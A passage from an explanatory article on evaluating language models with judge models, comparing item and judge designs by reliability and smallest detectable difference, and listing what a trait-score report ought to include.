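After estimating the components, the evaluator can compare designs before paying for them. Suppose the pilot gives these variances on a ten-point scale: 0.10 between models, 0.60 for model × item (including the random draw of the response), 0.04 for model × judge and 0.60 for the remaining disagreement about single responses. Every model answers the same items, and in a rotation the same judge grades all the models' responses to an item. The smallest detectable difference is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

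| Design | Responses per model | Gradings per model | Ranking reliability | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 items, one judge | 30 | 30 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 30 items, three judges in rotation | 30 | 30 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 300 items, one judge | 300 | 300 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 30 items, all three judges | 30 | 90 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 90 items, three judges in rotation | 90 | 90 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

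Model × judge is by far the smallest error component, but with one judge it limits reliability to 0.71 however many items the evaluator adds. If responses are cheap, the best of these designs is 90 items with judges in rotation. If each response is an expensive simulated conversation, 30 items with all three judges may be better. A team that needs to detect differences of 0.3 points would have to add both items and judges, improve the rubric, or accept that the test can't detect differences that small.

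Counterbalancing largely removes the effects of option order and scale direction, so they don't belong in this calculation. The pilot needs counterbalancing too, or a preference for the first option will look like a real difference between items or models.

### What to report

Published results rarely include enough information to decide where to spend an evaluation budget. Anand examined 628 papers that used judge models, and fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. Between 46% and 67% gave any measure of uncertainty, depending on who coded the papers.

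A useful report of a trait score would include:

- the claim the score supports, such as a ranking or a comparison with a limit, and whether it covers only these items, prompts and judges or others like them;
- the exact versions of the tested models and judges, the test dates, the temperature, and the full text of the prompts and rubric;
- the numbers of items, wordings, runs and judges, and which of them the design crossed;
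- the variance components, so that other evaluators can plan their own tests;
- the standard error or smallest detectable difference, with a list of the sources it covers;
- separate scores for each judge and each wording, and the share of items without a valid answer.

An evaluator who can afford only one judge and one wording can still publish a useful score, but should describe the width of its interval as a minimum. In the GPT-5 system card, which Messing quotes, OpenAI similarly warned that its intervals could be too narrow because it calculated them by resampling the model's attempts at each problem.
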